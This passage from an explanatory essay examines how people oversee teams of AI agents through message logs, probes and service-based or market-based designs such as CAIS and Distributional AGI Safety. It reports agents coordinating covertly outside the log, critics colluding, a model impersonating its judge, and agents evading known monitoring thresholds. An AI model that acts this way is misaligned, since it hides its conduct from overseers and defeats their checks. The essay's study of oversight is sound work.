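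Collecting the extra information was fairly simple. A program between the agents and their language models copied every request and response, so the agents did not have to change. A company that runs its own agents can easily make this improvement, but a customer dealing with another company's agents, whose instructions are private, may not be able to.

Logs can be useful even when the diagnosis of each failure is unreliable. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures in the Magentic-One logs. A developer could start with that agent without knowing exactly what went wrong in each run.

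These studies were possible only because the agents had left a record that people could read. The experts behind MAST could recognize an ignored request or a careless check in systems they had not built. If the agents had exchanged coded data, the experts would first have had to learn each system's code.

A single agent can leave a readable log too, so this doesn't establish that splitting a system into agents makes it easier to oversee. Chen and colleagues' collection includes one single-agent system, a programming agent. They found the right step in 29.6% of its failures, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two teams of agents. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that messages between agents made the cause easier to find.

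### Reasons that stay out of the message

A message doesn't always include the reasoning behind it. In step 1 of the carpet example, the lead may have overlooked the stage, or it may have assumed that the plan reader would leave it out. The first problem would need a check against the customer's request and the second would need clearer instructions, but both produce the same message. Asking agents to explain their reasoning helps only if they then act on it, and acting against stated reasoning was the second most common failure in MAST.

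Zheng and colleagues found indirect evidence of what they call a "knows-but-won't-say gap", meaning that models can hold information they don't express. They gave small language models the logs from Who&When and trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out the faulty step. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right on at most 14.3%.

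The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the model did not. The probe might have learned where in a log errors usually occur. Zheng and colleagues also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and those that produced its answer. This raised the model's accuracy to 30.2%, which suggests that the model already contained at least some information about where the error was.

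### When no single message is at fault

Each agent can also behave acceptably while the group does not. Suppose a company lets every agent spend up to €500 without approval, and ten agents each buy a €450 licence for the same program. A reviewer who checks the agents one by one finds ten permitted purchases, but the company has spent €4,500 when one shared licence might have been enough. Looking for a decisive step doesn't help much here either, because cancelling any one purchase leaves the other nine.

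*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that accidents can arise from interactions between components even when every component works as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole. In the example, someone has to add up the purchases across all the logs, or give one agent a budget for the whole company.

The forecasting experiments by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov include less obvious cases. In one, a correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticized one another's forecasts. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Revising a forecast after criticism and relying on a colleague's research are both normal, so a reviewer would have to compare the messages with the evidence to see that something had gone wrong, as with the customer whose mild preference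 for Friday gradually turned into an order for express delivery.

The transcript can also make a group's decision look more carefully considered than it was, as in the debates where models criticized one another fiercely but almost never changed their answers.

### Communication outside the log

A message log covers only the channels someone thought to record. It can miss changes to shared files, for example, just as a forwarder in E can't record requests that bypass it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately turned out to have coordinated.

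An empty message log is weak evidence that agents worked independently, because they may have influenced each other through shared files or services. This matters whenever people treat agreement between agents as confirmation. Recording every file and tool the agents use would help, but it also gives reviewers more to read. It is often simpler to make sure beforehand that agents meant to work separately have no files or services in common.

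### Agents that exchange numbers

Some researchers have agents communicate without words. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. To write a message, it has to reduce these to one token at a time, and the receiving model has to turn the tokens back into numbers. Passing the numbers directly avoids these conversions and may preserve information that the words would lose.

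Zou, Yang and colleagues did this in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). In outline, their method works as follows:

1. The first agent reads the task. Instead of writing out its reasoning, it feeds its internal numbers back into itself for a set number of steps.
2. It passes its working memory to the next agent. This contains the numbers the model has stored for everything it has read and worked out so far.
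3. The next agent continues from there in the same way.
4. Only the last agent writes text, which is the answer.

The agents generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens than teams that communicated in text, and finished about four times as fast. They were also up to 14.6% more accurate than the comparison methods. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li inserted one model's internal numbers into a second model partway through the second model's calculation. This improved results by up to 27% over communication in text, with less than a quarter of the computation.

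These savings mean giving up a readable record. If the carpet team worked this way, its log would contain the customer's request, many numbers and a price of €2,880. The customer could still see that the price was wrong, but nobody could tell from the log that the lead had forgotten the stage. Replacing an agent would also be harder, because a model can use another's internal numbers only if the two are compatible or someone has trained a converter between them.

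People could save the numbers and train probes to interpret them, but a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and training it requires examples with known answers. Zheng and colleagues trained their probes on the labels in Who&When, which three people had produced by spending 84 hours reading what agents wrote.

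## Proposals to build general AI from many limited services

A message log can help people find out why a team of agents failed. Some researchers hope to limit what can go wrong beforehand by changing how people build broadly capable AI. They propose that society get the abilities it wants from many systems that each do a limited job, so nobody would need to build a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

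### Programs that pay one another

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed that programs buy and sell services and computing resources. They called such systems agoric, from the Greek word for marketplace. The programs behave like actors and hold capabilities, as in E, a language Miller later worked on, but they must also pay for the processor time and memory they use.

Suppose a user asks a map program to show the way to a hotel, and the map program asks a route finder for the route. The payments might be:

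| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Route finder pays the computer's owner for processor time | 4 cents |
| Map program pays the route finder | 5 cents |
| Map program pays the computer's owner for processor time | 2 cents |
| User pays the map program | 8 cents |

The user pays 6 cents for computing, and each program earns its author a 1-cent royalty. If the user owns the computer and both programs, the money just circulates, but the prices still carry information.

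For example, the route finder has to decide whether to keep the route in memory in case it is requested again. Miller and Drexler suggest storing a result if storage costs less than recalculating it each time. If the route finder expects two requests an hour, recalculating would cost 8 cents an hour, so it should store the route when memory costs 3 cents an hour. If other programs then bid the price of memory up to 10 cents, it should delete the route. This frees memory for them, although the route finder has no information about which programs they are or what they are doing. Prices therefore help with modularity, because a program can use them to account for what its choices cost the rest of the system.

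Charging programs for resources also keeps them from crowding one another out. A common kind of scheduler gives every process an equal turn, so a program that splits itself into nine processes gets 90% of the processor when its only rival has one. If programs have to buy processor time, splitting up gains them nothing. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) sets out an auction for processor time and a way for programs to negotiate over storage.

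A buyer also needs to know which sellers to trust. Bad reputations are of little use if a cheat can return under a new name, so Miller and Drexler expected buyers to look for sellers with good reputations. A program without a record could post a bond, which it would lose if it did poor work. Both sides would have to trust someone to hold the money and judge the result.

The case for this approach rested mainly on an analogy with human markets. Some experimental support came from simple programs that traded in an auction and reached about the same efficiency as people. But the overhead of accounting and negotiation can exceed the value of a small job, which Miller and Drexler gave as one reason nobody had built a full agoric system. They expected programs to group into something like firms, with little trade inside them.

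They also thought that such a market could be intelligent. Human society can do things that no individual could, such as develop the computer industry, even though society as a whole typically has no goals. A market of programs might likewise achieve a wide range of goals that people brought to it, while having none of its own.

### Services that finish their work

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a similar idea to AI far more capable than people. Researchers often pictured such AI as a single, self-improving agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task a person can. They worried that almost any long-term goal would give it reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. In a conversation around 1990, Marvin Minsky gave the example of a machine that tries to play the best possible game of chess and turns everything within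 reach into chess-playing machinery.

Drexler replied that this reasoning applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system has to translate a sentence, and taking over a power station would only waste time, however intelligent the system is.

Drexler called the alternative comprehensive AI services. Each service has a limited task, budget and amount of time. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. A translation service, for instance, relies on a separate service to collect experience from its use and build a better version, which people can test before they adopt it. Drexler argued that services could together do everything an AGI could.

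Engineering design shows how this might work. With the details filled in for a water pump, the steps are roughly:

1. One service talks to the customer and describes the pump he or she wants.
2. Another turns the description into technical specifications.
3. Others propose designs, simulate them and score the results, repeating this until a design is good enough.
4. Others screen the design and compare it with competing ones, and people decide whether to build it.

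None of these services needs a goal that extends beyond its own part of the work.

### Checking services separately

Drexler accepted that people might never understand what happens inside each service. Developers can still control what enters and leaves a service, what it may remember and which other services it can use. A service can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages.

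Developers can also test a service in many settings before adding it to a larger system. Tests of a general agent are harder to interpret, because an agent with its own goals might have a reason to behave well only during the test. Once the services work together, their requests to one another show what the system is doing. In Drexler's example of a system that organizes food production, requests about cooking and delivery would be normal, but a request about making nerve poisons should set off a warning.

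Some services would criticize the proposals of others. They might conspire to let a harmful plan through, but Drexler thought this would be easy to prevent. A conspiracy is fragile if there are many critics with different knowledge, they remember nothing from earlier tasks, and any one of them can expose the plan.

### Is a single agent more useful?

Richard Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

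Ngo doubted that every task can be divided among services. For example, commenting on Drexler's ideas required Ngo to keep an overall impression of them in mind, drawing on conversations, reading and background knowledge, and to revise that impression along the way. Ngo couldn't see how services could share that work. Even when a task can be divided, many services would need the same basic abilities, so merging them would probably be more efficient.

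Drexler thought that a general agent would have to contain the same functions anyway, and that packing them into one opaque system would only hide them. Services could also share a single interface, so a user might not notice the divisions between them. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that services couldn't do the work, but it doesn't show that they would be as cheap as a unified agent.

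Competition could also push people out of the system. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company may drop the executive and tell the AI to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous but thought there would be little pressure to do it. Machines may have to make very fast decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile, but strategic decisions usually leave people time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. However, their choice is a real check only if they understand the options well enough to reject a bad one.

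Ngo worried most about the service that coordinates the others. To run a project lasting months, it has to understand the world, plan far ahead and respond to surprises. If it developed a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Drexler would divide this job too, because consulting users, choosing services, supplying resources and monitoring quality are all limited tasks. Neither had experimental evidence on whether a divided coordinator could keep up with a unified one.

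### Goals that no part has

A collection of services can also behave as if it had a goal even when none of its parts has one. Suppose one service on a news site writes headlines, another measures which get the most clicks, and a third gives those headlines to the first as examples for the next batch. Each task ends within minutes, but after a year the headlines may be much angrier, as if the system had a long-term goal of holding people's attention. Testing the services one at a time would not have revealed this.

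Drexler compared such tendencies to those of an economy, which acquires resources and improves its technology without having a will. The comparison is fair up to a point, since the system as a whole won't plan to stop people from switching it off, but it can still do harm. Drexler acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and called for research on how groups of services come to act like agents. He also thought that people could use advanced services to build a dangerous AGI, and that someone probably would unless others prevented it.

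### An AGI that nobody built

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider the possibility that general intelligence will first arise from a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Suppose no single agent can produce a financial report. Agent A could ask B to find company filings, C to extract the figures and D to write code that analyses the trends, then combine the results. If enough agents can find and hire one another through protocols such as A2A, the network might eventually be able to do any task a person can. Tomašev and colleagues call this a patchwork AGI.

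A company that builds a single AGI can test it before release, but a patchwork of agents might have no developer and no clear starting date. It could develop gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to regulate dealings between agents as well as the agents themselves. They propose four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside institutions such as courts and insurers. The layers help most if they don't all fail for the same reason.

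Under the proposed market rules, a job might go like this:

1. An agent joins the market with an unforgeable digital identity tied to a legally identified owner. It registers a role, such as data analyst, which determines the tools and data it can use.
2. Before it accepts a high-stakes job, it deposits a bond, much as Miller and Drexler had suggested.
3. A tamper-resistant log records its decisions and transactions.
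4. An AI judge compares the finished work with the contract, and payment is automatic if the work passes. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent was negligent or malicious, the agent loses its bond.
5. If the agent's transactions suddenly surge, an automatic circuit breaker slows it down. In an emergency, the circuit breaker can pause most of the market.

Agents would also pay for the harm they cause others. If an agent fills a shared database with repetitive text, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the amount of repetition, so text that is 95% redundant would be expensive to add. They note that repetition is sometimes useful, so the fee would have to vary with the task.

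Monitors would look for groups of agents that exchange a lot of information and stay together, since these might be turning into the core of a patchwork AGI. Some warning thresholds would be secret, because agents could learn to stay just below any limit they knew.

### What is still only a proposal

Tomašev and colleagues did not test this market. They describe it as a framework for a future network and say that many of the framework's measures "are yet to be fully developed in practice". The AI judge is an obvious weak point. In the debate-training experiments, a model without an opponent learned to impersonate the judge, and judges in a market would face agents with money at stake.

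The plan also calls for people to approve agents' actions before they affect the outside world, which may be impractical for a group as large as the one in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. The market needs some central control, such as a register of identities. If a powerful company or the patchwork itself took over this control, it could switch off the protections or use them against others.

Owners may not want their agents to join a regulated market either. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful owners could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper that Tomašev co-wrote, treats an unplanned economy with open borders as the default. A regulated market would have to attract agents away from that economy, or governments would have to require them to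 join.

### Limited jobs, general models

Current systems resemble these proposals in some ways. A lead agent's workers each do a particular job, often on a limited budget, and then stop. AI companies run models on their own computers and charge for each use, much as Miller and Drexler expected software companies to do. But Miller and Drexler predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", and so far agents seldom trade with one another. Usually a lead agent assigns the work and people set the budget.

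The parts are quite different from those Drexler described. He expected that a translation system might know a great deal about the world but would reliably lack unrelated skills, such as driving a car. A single language model can translate, write programs and give legal advice. A model assigned to summarize invoices may also be able to write malicious code, and a prompt injection in an invoice might make it do so. Its limits therefore have to come from the tools and permissions it is given.

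Testing also gives less assurance when every service uses the same general model. An agent that summarizes a thousand invoices correctly may behave differently after an unusual message. A fault in the model can affect the workers and their critics at once, and critics that share a model lack the differences in knowledge that were supposed to make collusion fragile. OpenAI now sometimes trains models to cooperate, and in July 2026 some of its agents coordinated when they were meant to work separately. Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion are still sensible, but developers have to create them deliberately.

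Ngo was largely right that merging abilities into one system would be efficient. But a general model can still do a limited job, so merging abilities doesn't require giving the model a long-term goal. How limited the jobs remain depends on the people who assign them. Some jobs already have no natural end, such as maintaining a company's code on a regular schedule.

Tomašev and colleagues based their argument for a patchwork AGI partly on the weaknesses of individual models, most of which could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single model may become general before any network of weaker ones does. Tomašev and colleagues say their rules could also govern dealings between several AGIs, and this now seems at least as likely a use as governing a patchwork.
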